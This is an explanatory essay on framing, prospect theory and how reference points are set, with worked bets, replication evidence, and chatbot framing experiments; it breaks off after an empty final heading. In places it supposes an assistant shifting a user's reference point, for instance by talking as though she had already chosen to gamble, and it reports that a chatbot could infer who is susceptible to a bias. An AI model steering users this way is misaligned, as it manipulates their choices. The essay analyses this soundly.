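# How AI assistants frame options, and how reference points shape what people choose

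## What are frames, reference points and loss aversion?

A frame is a way of describing a choice that leaves the options and their outcomes unchanged. A surgeon can tell a patient that 90% of people survive an operation or that 10% die, and both statements describe the same results. People often choose differently under the two descriptions. The leading explanation is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. The theory holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, the outcome they treat as neutral, rather than by the total wealth or health it leaves them with. A change of wording can move that reference point.

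AI assistants are a new setting for framing. When a user asks a chatbot about a treatment or a job offer, the way it describes the options can influence which one the user says they prefer, even when every statement in the description is true.

### The value function

Expected utility theory, the standard model before prospect theory, multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Prospect theory does the same sum but replaces utility with a value function, v, and probability with a decision weight, w. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) defines the value of a gamble that yields x with probability p and y with probability q as w(p)v(x) + w(q)v(y), where x and y are changes from the reference point. The weight w(p) is higher than the stated probability when that probability is small and lower when it is moderate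 or large.

The value function v equals zero at the reference point and flattens out in both directions. Going from a $10 gain to a $20 gain adds more value than going from $110 to $120, and the same holds for losses. Economists call this diminishing sensitivity. The function also has a kink at zero, because it is steeper for losses than for gains. That steepness is loss aversion, and the coefficient λ measures it. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*, give a popular formula, here with the same curvature α on both sides:

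v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses.

When λ = 2, a loss weighs twice as much as a gain of the same size. When λ = 1, they weigh the same, and when λ is below 1, the person is gain-seeking.

### One bet, three reference points

Suppose a person with wealth W can accept or decline a bet with an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100. The bet gains $5 on average. Suppose also that λ = 2, that the probabilities are not weighted and, for simplicity, that α = 1, which makes value linear on each side of the kink.

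| Reference point | Change if the bet wins | Change if the bet loses | Value of betting | Value of declining | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | +110 | −100 | −45 | 0 | Decline |
| W − 100 | +210 | 0 | 105 | 100 | Accept |
| W + 110 | 0 | −210 | −210 | −220 | Accept |

In the first row, the possible loss counts as 200, so the bet is worth half of 110 minus half of 200. In the second row, every outcome is a gain or zero, so the extra weight on losses doesn't apply and the bet's $5 advantage decides the choice. In the third row, every outcome is a loss or zero, so the double weight applies to both options and the bet's advantage still decides the choice. In all three rows, the person ends up with W + 110 or W − 100 if she accepts, and W if she declines. With these numbers, she accepts if her reference point is more than $90 above or below her present wealth, and declines if it is closer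 than that.

An assistant could encourage the second reading by suggesting that she count the $100 as already spent. Declining would then return $100, and betting would return either $210 or nothing. It could encourage the third by suggesting that she think of the $110 as already hers. Declining would then cost $110 for certain, and betting would cost either nothing or $210. The arithmetic is correct in both cases. Whether she would adopt the suggested reference point is an empirical question, since her present circumstances and expectations also help to set it.

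The straight-line value function makes the bet in the second row look too attractive. With α = 0.88, the median that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, the bet is worth about 55 from W − 100, against 58 for declining, so she turns it down. From W + 110 she still accepts, by a wider margin than with the straight line. Diminishing sensitivity makes people cautious among gains and more willing to gamble among losses, and from W − 100 that caution outweighs the bet's $5 advantage in expected value.

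At the race track, Tversky and Kahneman found a real-life counterpart to the third row. A bettor who is $140 down considers putting $10 on a 15-to-1 long shot in the last race. If he compares the outcomes with the money he has now, he could gain $140 or lose $10. If he compares them with what he had that morning, he could break even or finish $150 down. The theory implies more risk-taking under the second comparison, and long shots are in fact most popular in the last race of the day.

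### The disease problem

In the best-known demonstration of framing, only the wording changes. Tversky and Kahneman asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people unless the United States acted, and to choose between two programs. One group of 152 read that "200 people will be saved" under Program A, and that Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose Program A.

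A second group, of 155 people, read about the same programs in terms of deaths. Under Program C, "400 people will die." Program D had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. This time only 22% chose the certain outcome, and 78% chose the gamble. Program C is Program A reworded, and D is B reworded, though some researchers doubt that readers take the same information from both wordings.

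Prospect theory explains the reversal by a shift in the reference point. A reader who sees "saved" tends to start from 600 deaths and count survivors as gains, while one who sees "die" tends to start from no deaths and count deaths as losses. As gains or losses grow, each additional life has less effect on how good or bad the outcome seems. Saving 600 people therefore seems less than three times as good as saving 200, so a one-third chance of saving 600 is less attractive than saving 200 for certain. Likewise, 600 deaths seem less than one and a half times as bad as 400, so a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths seems better than 400 for certain.

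Loss aversion plays no part in the disease problem. When both options are losses, λ multiplies both and cancels out. The choices there depend on the curve of the value function and on how people weight probabilities, whereas refusing the $110/$100 bet at W depends on the kink. Evidence for one effect is therefore not evidence for the other, though popular accounts of framing tend to confuse the two.

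### Equivalence framing and emphasis framing

The disease problem is an example of equivalence framing, which describes the same facts in logically equivalent ways. Emphasis framing stresses some true facts over others, so the information differs between versions. *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects* (Kühberger, 2023) gives the example of government help for the poor, which a speaker can present as a humanitarian act or as a spending problem. People can respond differently to these two presentations without contradicting themselves, because each gives them a different consideration to weigh. Liking a project with a 70% chance of success but disliking one with a 30% chance of failure is harder to defend, because the odds are the same.

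Much of what people call framing in politics and the media is emphasis framing. Kühberger cites a count of 380 papers from 1997 to 2007 that classified about 60% as emphasis framing and only about 20% as equivalence framing. An assistant's answer will usually contain both. An assistant that summarizes a drug's leaflet in four sentences has to leave out most of the leaflet, which is emphasis framing, and state the remaining risks in positive or negative terms, which is equivalence framing.

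Some kinds of framing have larger effects than others. Describing a single attribute positively or negatively, such as calling beef 80% lean or 20% fat, seems to shift people's judgments reliably, though the effect shrinks or disappears once they have tasted the product. In meta-analyses, whether an appeal stresses the benefits of acting or the harms of not acting has very small and mostly insignificant effects.

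When American legislators debated letting shops charge more for credit-card purchases, the card industry asked that the difference be called a cash discount rather than a credit-card surcharge. Tversky and Kahneman explain that the label marks one of the two prices as normal, and that people give up a discount more readily than they pay a surcharge.

### How secure are these findings?

The choice patterns behind prospect theory have held up well. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020), Kai Ruggeri and colleagues gave the questions from the 1979 paper to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. The results replicated for 94% of the items and 12 of the 13 contrasts between items, though most effects were smaller than in 1979. The one contrast that failed tested the switch from caution over gains to gambling over losses, which the disease problem relies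 on. Ruggeri and colleagues attribute the failure to the particular question, because participants were nearly indifferent between its options in both versions. That is plausible, but this switch was also the effect that varied most between countries.

In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Klein, Ratliff and colleagues ran the disease problem alongside other classic experiments in 36 samples with 6,344 participants. It was among the ten effects out of 13 that replicated consistently. During the COVID pandemic, which made the scenario more realistic, Gaines tried the experiment and did not get the original result, but other researchers did. Otterbring and colleagues, for example, found the effect with both real and hypothetical diseases. Their study appears in FORRT's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. Kühberger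 reports that the effect changes in size across the many variants researchers have tried but does not disappear.

It is less clear how many individuals framing affects. Kühberger writes that about a quarter of participants show no framing effect, but the 1981 design cannot measure that share because each student saw only one wording. If the two groups were alike, the drop from 72% to 22% for the certain program means that at least half of the students would have switched from it to the gamble when the wording changed. Nearly half might have chosen the same program under either wording.

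Loss aversion needs separate evidence, because none of the questions that Ruggeri and colleagues reran combines a gain and a loss in one gamble. For decades researchers took λ to be 2.25, a median that Tversky and Kahneman obtained in 1992 from 25 graduate students making choices without real stakes. A much better estimate comes from Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), who pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, the published version of the 2021 working paper. Their mean was 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102, so the λ = 2 in the worked example is a fair round number.

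Earlier, narrower meta-analyses gave lower estimates. One, on consumers' brand choices, gave 1.49 or 1.73 depending on the model, and another, which reanalyzed raw data on gambles that mix gains and losses, gave 1.31. Selective publication might also have inflated the published estimates. Brown and colleagues found that values in unpublished papers were about 0.27 lower, a difference too uncertain to separate from chance. Even if it is real, correcting for it would leave λ near 1.7. These disagreements hardly matter for the $110/$100 bet, because the person in the example, judging it from W, declines at any λ above 1.1.

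It is harder to establish whether loss aversion is general than whether its average exceeds 1. Chapman and colleagues (2024) classified about a quarter of the people in their student laboratory samples as gain-seeking, and found substantially more such people outside those samples. The meta-analysis by Brown and colleagues does not refute this. Almost 94% of its estimates lie above 1, but each estimate is a mean or median for a whole group, and a group's median can exceed 1 even when a large minority is gain-seeking. The findings do conflict on whether students are more loss-averse than other people, since Brown and colleagues found somewhat higher values in general populations than among students. An assistant that assumed λ = 2 for every user would misjudge many of them, even though that value is right for the average.

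Critics also question what produces the pattern. Some attribute it to a preference for leaving things as they are. This is difficult to rule out with the $110/$100 bet, because a person who declines it both avoids a possible loss and does nothing. *A meta-analysis of query theory*, which covers 27 papers, notes a lack of clear evidence that people react more emotionally to losses, and supports an account based on attention and memory. Frames had a modest effect on the order in which people thought of considerations (d = 0.34), and that order explained part of the frames' effect on choice.

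### Why an assistant must pick some wording

Tversky and Kahneman used "decision frame" to mean the chooser's own conception of a problem, which depends partly on the wording and partly on the chooser's norms, habits and character. An assistant controls only the wording, but it has to choose some wording, and that includes choices that hardly look like framing, such as whether to take a user's questions one at a time.

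In one of their experiments, they asked 150 people to make two decisions at the same time. In the first, 84% took a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of winning $1,000; in the second, 87% took a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Together, the two popular choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected, which only 3% of people chose together, give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether the person wins or loses. When they showed the combined gambles to another 86 people, all of them chose the better one.

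Here one description is plainly more helpful than the other. For the disease problem and the $110/$100 bet, no such addition shows which description to use. An assistant that gives both wordings still has to put one first. Stating only final wealth, W + 110 or W − 100, is also a frame, and it may soften the user's reaction to a loss. Tversky and Kahneman observed that people are normally unaware that another description might have changed their preference, so a user is unlikely to ask for one.

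## What sets a person's reference point?

Prospect theory predicts choices once a researcher knows the reference point, but it has no rule for finding one. Harry Markowitz faced the same problem before the theory existed. In 1952 he measured gains and losses from "customary wealth", but admitted that he had no formula for it when it differed from present wealth (Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu, 2020, *Searching for the Reference Point*). In 1991 Tversky and Kahneman wrote that the reference point is usually a person's current position, but that aspirations, expectations, norms and comparisons with other people can influence it too. Without a rule, a researcher can explain almost any choice by picking a suitable reference point afterwards.

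### The candidates

Suppose a worker earns $48,000 and has two job offers. One pays a fixed $55,000. The other is a sales job with an even chance of paying $45,000 or $70,000. A recruiter had led her to expect $62,000, and she hopes to reach $65,000 one day. She earned $58,000 before a layoff, her closest friend earns $52,000, and the advertisement prints an industry average of $56,000 in large type. The table shows what she would choose from each reference point if λ = 2 and value is linear on each side of the kink.

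| Candidate | Reference point | How the $55,000 looks | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | $48,000 | Gain of $7,000 | Sales job |
| Recent expectations | $62,000 | Loss of $7,000 | Sales job |
| Security level | $55,000 | Neutral | Fixed salary |
| Goal or aspiration | $65,000 | Loss of $10,000 | Sales job |
| Past pay | $58,000 | Loss of $3,000 | Fixed salary |
| Another person's pay | $52,000 | Gain of $3,000 | Fixed salary |
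| Salient figure | $56,000 | Loss of $1,000 | Fixed salary |

The security level is the best of the offers' worst outcomes. The fixed salary guarantees $55,000 and the sales job could pay as little as $45,000, so $55,000 is the most she can be sure of. With these numbers, she takes the sales job if her reference point is below $50,000 or above $60,000, and the fixed salary if it is between them. All seven figures are true of her situation, and a person describing the offers could mention any of them.

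### Kőszegi and Rabin's model

In the most developed account, people compare outcomes with what they recently expected. Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, observe that an employee who expected $60,000 will see a salary of $50,000 as a loss, even though it adds to her wealth. They also argue that most experiments that seem to show that the status quo is the reference point cannot separate it from expectations, because participants expected to keep what they had.

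Their model gives a person's utility from an outcome c, when she compares it with r, as

u(c|r) = m(c) + n(c|r).

Consumption utility, m, is the value of the outcome in itself, as in standard economics. Gain–loss utility, n, is the pleasure or pain of comparing the outcome, c, with the reference point, r. It equals μ(m(c) − m(r)), where the function μ has the kink and curvature of prospect theory's value function. If the choice involves several goods, the model compares each good separately and adds up the results, so a shopper can feel a gain in shoes and a loss in money from the same purchase.

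Expectations are rarely a single number, so the reference point can be a whole probability distribution, G. If the outcome is also uncertain, with distribution F, utility is the average over every pairing of a possible outcome with a possible reference outcome:

U(F|G) = ∫∫ u(c|r) dG(r) dF(c).

Someone who expected an even chance of $0 or $100 and receives $50 has mixed feelings, because $50 is a gain compared with $0 and a loss compared with $100. Loss aversion makes the loss feel stronger than the gain. For simplicity, the model leaves out probability weighting.

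What a person expects depends partly on what she plans to do. Kőszegi and Rabin assume that she predicts her own behavior correctly, which rules out any plan she would later abandon. When she knows which options she will have, a plan F is a personal equilibrium if

U(F|F) ≥ U(F′|F) for every available alternative F′.

Once she expects F, she wants to go through with it. Several plans can meet this condition. If people make the best plan they know they will carry out, they will choose the one of these with the highest U(F|F), which is called the preferred personal equilibrium. When she is unsure which options she will face, the reference distribution also averages over those possibilities.

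The $110/$100 bet shows how this works. Let consumption utility equal money, and let μ multiply gains by 1 and losses by 2.

| What she expected to do | Value of betting | Value of declining | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | −40 | 0 | Decline |
| Bet | −47.5 | −60 | Bet |

In the first row, her reference point is W. Betting gives her $5 of consumption utility on average, plus half of 110, minus half of 200. In the second row, her reference point is the bet, so declining feels like losing $110 in half the comparisons and gaining $100 in the other half, which comes to −110 + 50. Betting also exposes her to disappointment, but slightly less.

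Both plans are therefore personal equilibria. Declining is the preferred one, since 0 is better than −47.5. But if she already expects to bet, she prefers to bet. If she was unsure beforehand, she prefers to bet only if she had put the chance of betting above about 76%.

Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (2007), describe this as a kind of endowment effect for risk, in which people are less averse to a risk they expected to face than to the same risk when it comes as a surprise. In their insurance example, a person can pay $55 to avoid a 50% chance of having to pay $100. If she expected to pay nothing, she refuses, as prospect theory predicts. If she expected to spend the $55, she buys the insurance, because paying feels neutral, while going without it means either saving $55 or losing another $45. For decisions that people commit to long before the outcome, the paper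 adds a variant in which the chosen option itself becomes the reference point. Under this variant, she declines the $110/$100 bet.

The 2006 paper applies the model to a purchase. Suppose a pair of shoes is worth $100 to a shopper, with the same values for μ. If she never expected to buy shoes, she will pay up to $67. If she was sure she would get them for free, she will pay up to $100, because going home without them feels like a loss. If she was sure she would buy them for $60, she will pay up to $120, because she had already counted the $60 as spent. According to Kőszegi and Rabin, car dealers exploit this when they promise a very low price and raise it once the customer is used to the idea of owning the car. The model also implies that this tactic can backfire, because promising too low a price makes the real one look worse.

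### Six rules compared on the same choices

Baillon and colleagues tried to find out which rule people use. They gave 139 students and employees of the Technical University of Moldova 70 choices between two options, most of them gambles. Each participant had a one-in-three chance of playing one choice for real. The average prize was 330 lei, over half a typical Moldovan's weekly pay, and two participants won about a week's pay.

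The researchers picked gambles for which the rules imply very different reference points. The table shows the reference point under each rule for a choice between a gamble that pays 100 or nothing with equal probability and one that pays 75 with a 25% chance and 25 otherwise. It treats the participation fee as zero, and also shows the estimated share of people who used each rule across the experiment.

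| Rule | Reference point in the example | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 0 | 30% |
| Security level | 25 | 30% |
| Lowest of the best outcomes | 75 | 10% |
| Most likely payoff | 25 | 1% |
| Average payoff of each gamble | 50 and 37.5 | 6% |
| Full distribution of each gamble | The gamble itself | 20% |

The last rule is the committed-choice variant of Kőszegi and Rabin's model. The shares come from a Bayesian hierarchical model, which jointly estimates each person's loss aversion, curvature and probability weighting, and the probability that they follow each rule. It uses the whole group's answers to make each person's estimates more stable, which helps because the choices were noisy. Participants gave the same answer to a repeated question only 69% of the time. The fitted model predicted about 70% of the choices that the researchers had held back, which is close to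 the participants' own consistency.

In several alternative analyses, the status quo and the security level still accounted for 60% to 75% of participants. The share for the full distribution was less stable, falling to 10% when Baillon and colleagues left probability weighting out of the expectations-based rules, as Kőszegi and Rabin did in their model. Baillon and colleagues conclude that at most 20% of participants used an expectations-based rule, although the estimates in the table add up to 26%.

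The 30% for the status quo also calls for caution, because it may include people who had no reference point. Every gamble paid something, so a person who measured from the participation fee never faced a loss and would look the same in the data as a person with no reference point. Of the 43 people whom Baillon and colleagues describe as using the status quo, 12 behaved as expected utility theory predicts.

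The result for the security level fits older evidence. *Prospect Theory with Reference Points in the Opportunity Set* (Bleichrodt, 2006) reports that people choosing between a sure amount and a gamble often take the sure amount as their reference point and judge the gamble's outcomes against it. It cites a similar result for choices between certain impaired health and a risky treatment. When van Osch and colleagues asked people to think aloud about such choices, the most common reasoning was about how many years they could gain or lose compared with the certain option.

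### Evidence for expectations

Effort experiments suggest the opposite. In *Reference Points and Effort Provision*, Abeler, Falk and colleagues (2009) paid students in Bonn to count the zeros in tables of 150 digits for up to an hour, stopping whenever they liked. Each correct table added 20 cents to their earnings. Before starting, each student chose one of two sealed envelopes. One entitled them to their earnings, and the other to a fixed payment instead. The fixed payment was €3 for 60 students and €7 for another 60.

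In a standard model, the fixed payment should make no difference to effort. Each further table has a 50% chance of adding 20 cents, so it adds 10 cents on average, whatever the fixed payment is. Under Kőszegi and Rabin's model, the fixed payment matters a great deal. A student whose earnings are below it will be disappointed if she draws the earnings envelope, and each further table reduces that disappointment. Once her earnings exceed the fixed payment, each further table increases her disappointment if she draws the fixed payment instead. With the numbers used above for μ, another table is worth 15 cents below the fixed payment and 5 cents above it. Many students should therefore stop when their earnings equal the fixed payment.

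Many people stopped when their earnings matched the fixed payment. With the €3 payment, 15% stopped at exactly €3, against 1.7% of those with the €7 payment. With the €7 payment, 16.7% stopped at exactly €7, against 3.3% in the other group. Average earnings at the stopping point were €7.37 with the €3 payment and €9.22 with the €7 payment. The clustering at the payment amounts is stronger evidence than this difference in averages, which only just passes the usual test of significance in the simplest regression (standard error €0.92).

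Abeler and colleagues tested whether the students stopped at €3 because the instructions kept mentioning it. A third group of 60 read about "3 euros" just as often. This group earned 10 cents per table, and their envelopes held either their earnings or their earnings plus €3, so working more could no longer close the gap between the two envelopes. Only 3.3% stopped at €3, although 65% worked at least that long.

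These results don't prove that expectations set the reference point. The 2017 working version of *Searching for the Reference Point* points out that the security level explains them too. A student who works until her earnings equal the fixed payment gets that amount from either envelope, and working more can't raise her worst outcome. The fixed payment is therefore both something she half expects and the most she can guarantee herself. In the third group, €3 had no such role. Gneezy and colleagues later ran variations on this task and also got results that Kőszegi and Rabin's model does not predict.

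### The exchange experiments

Other tests use the endowment effect, in which people given either a mug or a pen prefer to keep whichever they happened to receive. The usual explanation is that owners treat giving up the object as a loss. Kőszegi and Rabin add that owners see it as a loss because they expected to keep the object. That would explain why John List found a much smaller effect among experienced sports card traders than among beginners, since experienced traders expect to part with most of what they acquire.

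In *Expectations as Endowments*, Ericson and Fuster (2011) varied people's expectations directly. They gave people an item and randomized the chance that they would be allowed to trade it. People with a lower chance of trading were more likely to keep the item when asked to choose. In a second experiment, people with a high chance of obtaining an item valued it 20–30% more than people with a low chance.

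Heffetz and List (2011), in *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, got a different result. They treated a mug and a pen identically except for the probability with which each participant expected to own each one. If expectations cause the endowment effect, people should have tended to prefer the object they expected to own. Heffetz and List found no evidence that expectations alone reproduced any of the original effect. *Randomizing Endowments* reports a larger series of experiments, with 930 participants, in which people faced some probability of being forced to exchange what they had. A higher probability should make people more willing to trade, because they can't count on keeping what they have, but the experiments provided only tentative support for this.

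Differences between people may account for some of the confusion. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, expecting to own something raises its value only for loss-averse people and lowers it for gain-seeking people. Chapman and colleagues found that a large minority of their samples were gain-seeking. Baillon and colleagues also found wide variation in λ, the measure of loss aversion. Its typical value ranged from 0.50 among people whose reference point was the lowest of the gambles' best outcomes to 2.44 among those who used each gamble's average payoff. In a mixed group the two reactions partly cancel, so an experiment that reports only the average can miss an effect present in most participants. These differences can't explain away every null result, but they do make a small average effect weak evidence about individuals.

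### Salience

A reference point may also need to be noticeable. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2025), in *Varying reference-point salience*, studied this in World Cup ski jumping, where 50 athletes qualify for the main event and the best 30 in its first round advance to the second. The qualifying result doesn't carry over, but a jumper who ranks 30th before the event still has some reason to expect to reach the second round, and slightly more than one who ranks 31st.

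Until the 2016–17 season, the ten leading athletes in the World Cup standings skipped qualification, so the jumper who was effectively 30th appeared as number 20 on the qualification list. From the next season everyone had to qualify, and the 30th jumper was listed as number 30. Athletes knew their effective rank in both periods, so the rule change made their position easier to see without giving them new information about where the cutoff lay.

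Krumer and colleagues analyzed 4,790 jumps and compared athletes just on either side of the line. After the change, those ranked 30th were about 30 percentage points more likely to reach the second round than those ranked 31st. Before it, the gap was 7.5 points, not distinguishable from zero, but that comparison used only 104 jumps and can't rule out a moderate effect. The reason for the gap is less certain than the gap itself. Krumer and colleagues think athletes try harder to avoid losing a place they expected, but a jumper who sees a 30 beside his name might instead be more confident.

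The results for the ski jumpers and the Bonn students are fairly consistent. Repeating "3 euros" had no effect on the students when the figure had no bearing on what more work could achieve. Rank 30 always mattered to the jumpers, but its effect showed clearly only when the number was in plain view. Making a figure prominent seems to have much effect only if the figure is relevant, though two studies of effort are weak evidence for a general rule about choices.

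### How fast reference points change

Kőszegi and Rabin assume that a person's reference point adjusts shortly after her beliefs do. If she learns that she won't receive a long-expected $100, she changes her beliefs at once, but five minutes later she still feels the missing money as a loss. Their model leaves the length of this delay to judgment. The reference point depends on the expectations she held between first focusing on the decision and shortly before the outcome. A shopper who has been thinking about shoes for weeks arrives with expectations she formed earlier, while one who notices a pair in the window has only the displayed price to base hers on.

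Reference points seem to adjust at very different speeds. The Bonn students learned the size of the fixed payment just before the main task, and about half an hour later it affected when they stopped working. Contestants on the television game *Deal or No Deal* seem to adjust more slowly. According to a study by Post and colleagues that Kőszegi and Rabin discuss, contestants turn down better offers from the bank if the most recent rounds have gone badly. One would expect this if they were still comparing the offers with the larger prizes they had recently hoped for.

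Past prices can influence people for much longer. Investors and homeowners are reluctant to sell for less than they paid, and the common explanation is that the purchase price remains their reference point. Kőszegi and Rabin suggest that the reference point is instead the price the owner expected to sell at, which is usually higher than what she paid. On their view, someone who bought a very risky share knowing she had a good chance of losing money should be less inclined to gamble on breaking even.

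No single speed of updating reference points fits the financial evidence. Shares have earned far more than bonds over the long run, and explaining this by loss aversion requires assuming that investors update their reference points over time. But the more investors update, the less reason they have to hold on to losing shares, as they often do. Baillon and colleagues give this as an example of researchers needing different reference points to explain different facts.

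### Why the answers conflict

Much of the disagreement arises because the candidates for the reference point so often coincide. In the $110/$100 bet, W is the status quo. It is also the security level, since declining guarantees it, and it is what the person expected if she didn't plan to gamble. We can't tell from her refusal which of these she used. Most experiments with mugs have the same problem. Even an experiment designed around expectations can change the security level along with them, as the envelope example shows.

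The Moldovan experiment separated the rules better, but it was a poor test of whether expectations set the reference point. Participants made 70 choices in about half an hour and didn't know which gambles were coming. In Kőszegi and Rabin's terms, these choices were closer to surprises than to planned decisions, and in a surprise the reference point is whatever the person expected before. For someone who expected only the participation fee, that would be the status quo. The method Baillon and colleagues used could not estimate the preferred personal equilibrium. They tested the committed-choice variant instead, which Kőszegi and Rabin intended for decisions such as insurance. So the 30% of participants who used the status quo are not strong evidence against expectations. The 30% who used the security level are harder to explain this way, because that reference point changed from one choice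 to the next.

People may also use more than one rule. Baillon and colleagues could assign 107 of the 139 participants to a single rule with a probability of at least 50%. The other 32 might have switched between rules or followed a method outside the six. The six did not include goals, aspirations or past choices, because these require information beyond the payoffs and probabilities.

A rule that uses only payoffs and probabilities gives the same reference point however the options are described. A person who always used the security level would start from 200 survivors in both versions of the disease problem and would choose the same program each time. Most of Tversky and Kahneman's students evidently did not follow this rule. The Moldovan experiment showed all its gambles in one format, as colored bars with amounts to be won, so it shows how people choose a reference point when the wording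 stays fixed. It provides little evidence about how far a change of wording can shift that point.

### Which reference points can words move?

Expectations are the easiest to change because people form them largely from what others tell them. The car dealer's promise changes the buyer's expectations, and a forecast can do the same if the person believes it. Even a true statement can have this effect. If a recruiter truthfully says that most candidates get $62,000, the worker in the first example may see $55,000 as a loss.

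A person's past pay and other people's pay are facts, and the person's goals are their own, but a speaker chooses which of these to mention, a choice called emphasis framing. Its effect probably depends on whether the figure already means something to the listener, and the €3 in the third Bonn group did not. There is less direct evidence for this than for expectations, because the experiments above did not vary which comparison a speaker mentioned.

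Wording shifts the reference point less easily when the status quo is a sum in the bank, though even then people can disagree about what counts as staying the same. Kőszegi and Rabin note that a worker whose pay is cut is still getting richer, so economists who call the cut a loss are measuring from the rate at which she had expected to get richer, not from her current wealth. A speaker can slip between these two reference points just as easily.

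The security level depends on the list of options. Suppose a person is choosing between an even chance of 100 or nothing and a gamble on 75 or 25, and an assistant adds a sure payment of 40. The most she can guarantee herself rises from 25 to 40, so 25, which used to be neutral, becomes a loss. Deciding which of twenty existing options to show is closer to framing than adding a new option, which strictly isn't framing because it changes the choice. Assistants constantly make such decisions when they shorten lists. Baillon and colleagues tested only pairs, so whether people apply the rule to longer lists is unknown.

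For the person considering the $110/$100 bet, the status quo and the security level are both W, and rewording the bet changes neither. An assistant would be more likely to shift her reference point by talking as though she had already decided to play. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, this works only if she comes to believe that her chance of playing is above about 76% and then sees the offer again before that expectation fades.

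## Do people choose differently when a chatbot changes the frame?

Most of the evidence on framing comes from questionnaires. A conversation could weaken the effect, because a user can ask for the figures in another form, or strengthen it, if the user trusts the chatbot or is tired of typing. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) presented six well-known decision problems in a chat window to see whether the usual effects would appear.

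### Six problems in a chat window

The study had 1,648 participants, and each saw one version of one problem. Three problems came from research on framing (548 people) and three from research on the status quo (1,100 people). The chatbot ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and followed a script, so everyone in a group read the same problem.

Some participants first had an easy chat, with yes-or-no questions such as whether they liked pop music. Others had a harder chat in which, for example, they compared four musicians whose fees and numbers of shows were described relative to one another ("twice as many shows"), and had to remember the fourth musician's details. Participants rated the harder chat as much more mentally demanding.

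Pilli and Nallur measured each effect with Cohen's h, which compares two proportions and is calculated as h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂. An h of 0.21 is roughly the difference between 50% and 60%, and an h of 0.73 the difference between 50% and 83%. The original disease problem had an h of about 1.05. Asterisks in the table mark effects statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Problem | What differed between versions | h after easy chat | h after demanding chat |
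|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel rescue | People "saved" or people who "will die" | 0.21 | 0.73* |
| Two restaurants | Distance in miles or in minutes by bus | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Car or public transport | Whether a note on emissions appeared | 0.23 | 0.57* |
| Road-safety budget | Which split was the current one | 0.78* | 0.79* |
| Inherited money | Which company it was already invested in | 0.08 | 0.04 |
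| College job | Which college the person already worked at | 0.46* | 0.58* |

The tunnel problem has the same structure as the disease problem. An accident has trapped 100 people, and one plan is certain to save 25, while the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Only the tunnel and restaurant problems use equivalence framing. The restaurant question gave the bus's average speed, so a reader could convert miles into minutes, and neither version of the chat had a clear effect.

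Pilli and Nallur call the transport problem "goal framing", but one group received more information, which gave its members a new reason to take the bus. They read that giving up a 20-mile car commute would save about 9 kg of carbon dioxide a day, "or more than 21,700 kg per year". The yearly figure is wrong, since 9 kg a day comes to less than 3,300 kg a year.

The "saved" and "die" wordings do seem to change choices in a chat, but it is uncertain whether a demanding conversation makes people more susceptible to framing, as the paper concludes. Such an effect would matter for assistants, because people often consult them in the middle of complicated tasks. With about 44 people in each group, the standard error of h is about 0.21, and the paper's confidence intervals are only half as wide as this implies. The gap between the two effects, 0.21 and 0.73, is about 1.7 correct standard errors,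 which could be chance. If we ignore the type of chat and average the two results, the tunnel problem has an effect of about 0.47, which is clearly above zero.

### Calling an option the status quo

A second paper, *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026), reports the choice rates for the three status quo problems. It has the same number of participants, preregistration and dataset as the status quo part of the first paper, so the two appear to describe the same experiment with 1,100 people.

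In the budget problem, a commission divides its money between safer cars and safer highways. After the easy chat, 51% chose a 60/40 split in favor of cars when the chatbot described it as the current budget, compared with 14% when the chatbot described an even split as the current budget and 23% when it mentioned no current budget. The results after the demanding chat were similar, at 47%, 16% and 20%.

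An honest assistant can choose whether to mention the current budget, but not which budget is current, so the relevant comparison for an assistant is between 51% and 23%. Even this gap may not be purely a framing effect, because the status quo wording in both problems adds a fact that might matter to a sensible person. A participant could reasonably assume that the commission had some reason for its present budget, and in the college problem, staying put also avoids a move across the country.

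The investment problem showed no status quo effect. The participant inherits money and chooses between a moderate-risk and a high-risk company. About three-quarters chose the moderate-risk company, whichever one the money was already in. One group's figures in the published table imply the opposite, but they fit the reported effect size only if two entries are swapped. The groups were also badly unbalanced by gender. After the easy chat, 45 of the 58 people whose inheritance was in the moderate-risk company were women, compared with 10 of the 54 in the other group. If men were more willing to take the risk, this imbalance would have exaggerated a status quo effect, so it doesn't explain why none appeared.

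Pilli and Nallur also tested whether a language model could predict what each person would choose. They gave GPT-4.1 the participants' demographic details and chat transcripts, and across the status quo problems it was right at most 68.5% of the time. Replacing people's replies with random text hardly changed its accuracy. The model seems to have relied on the problem rather than the person. For example, when the even budget was the status quo, it predicted that all 137 people would choose it, and 117 did. Pilli and Nallur warn that a chatbot could work out from a conversation who is susceptible to a bias, but their experiment provides little support for this.

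### Steering people toward a book

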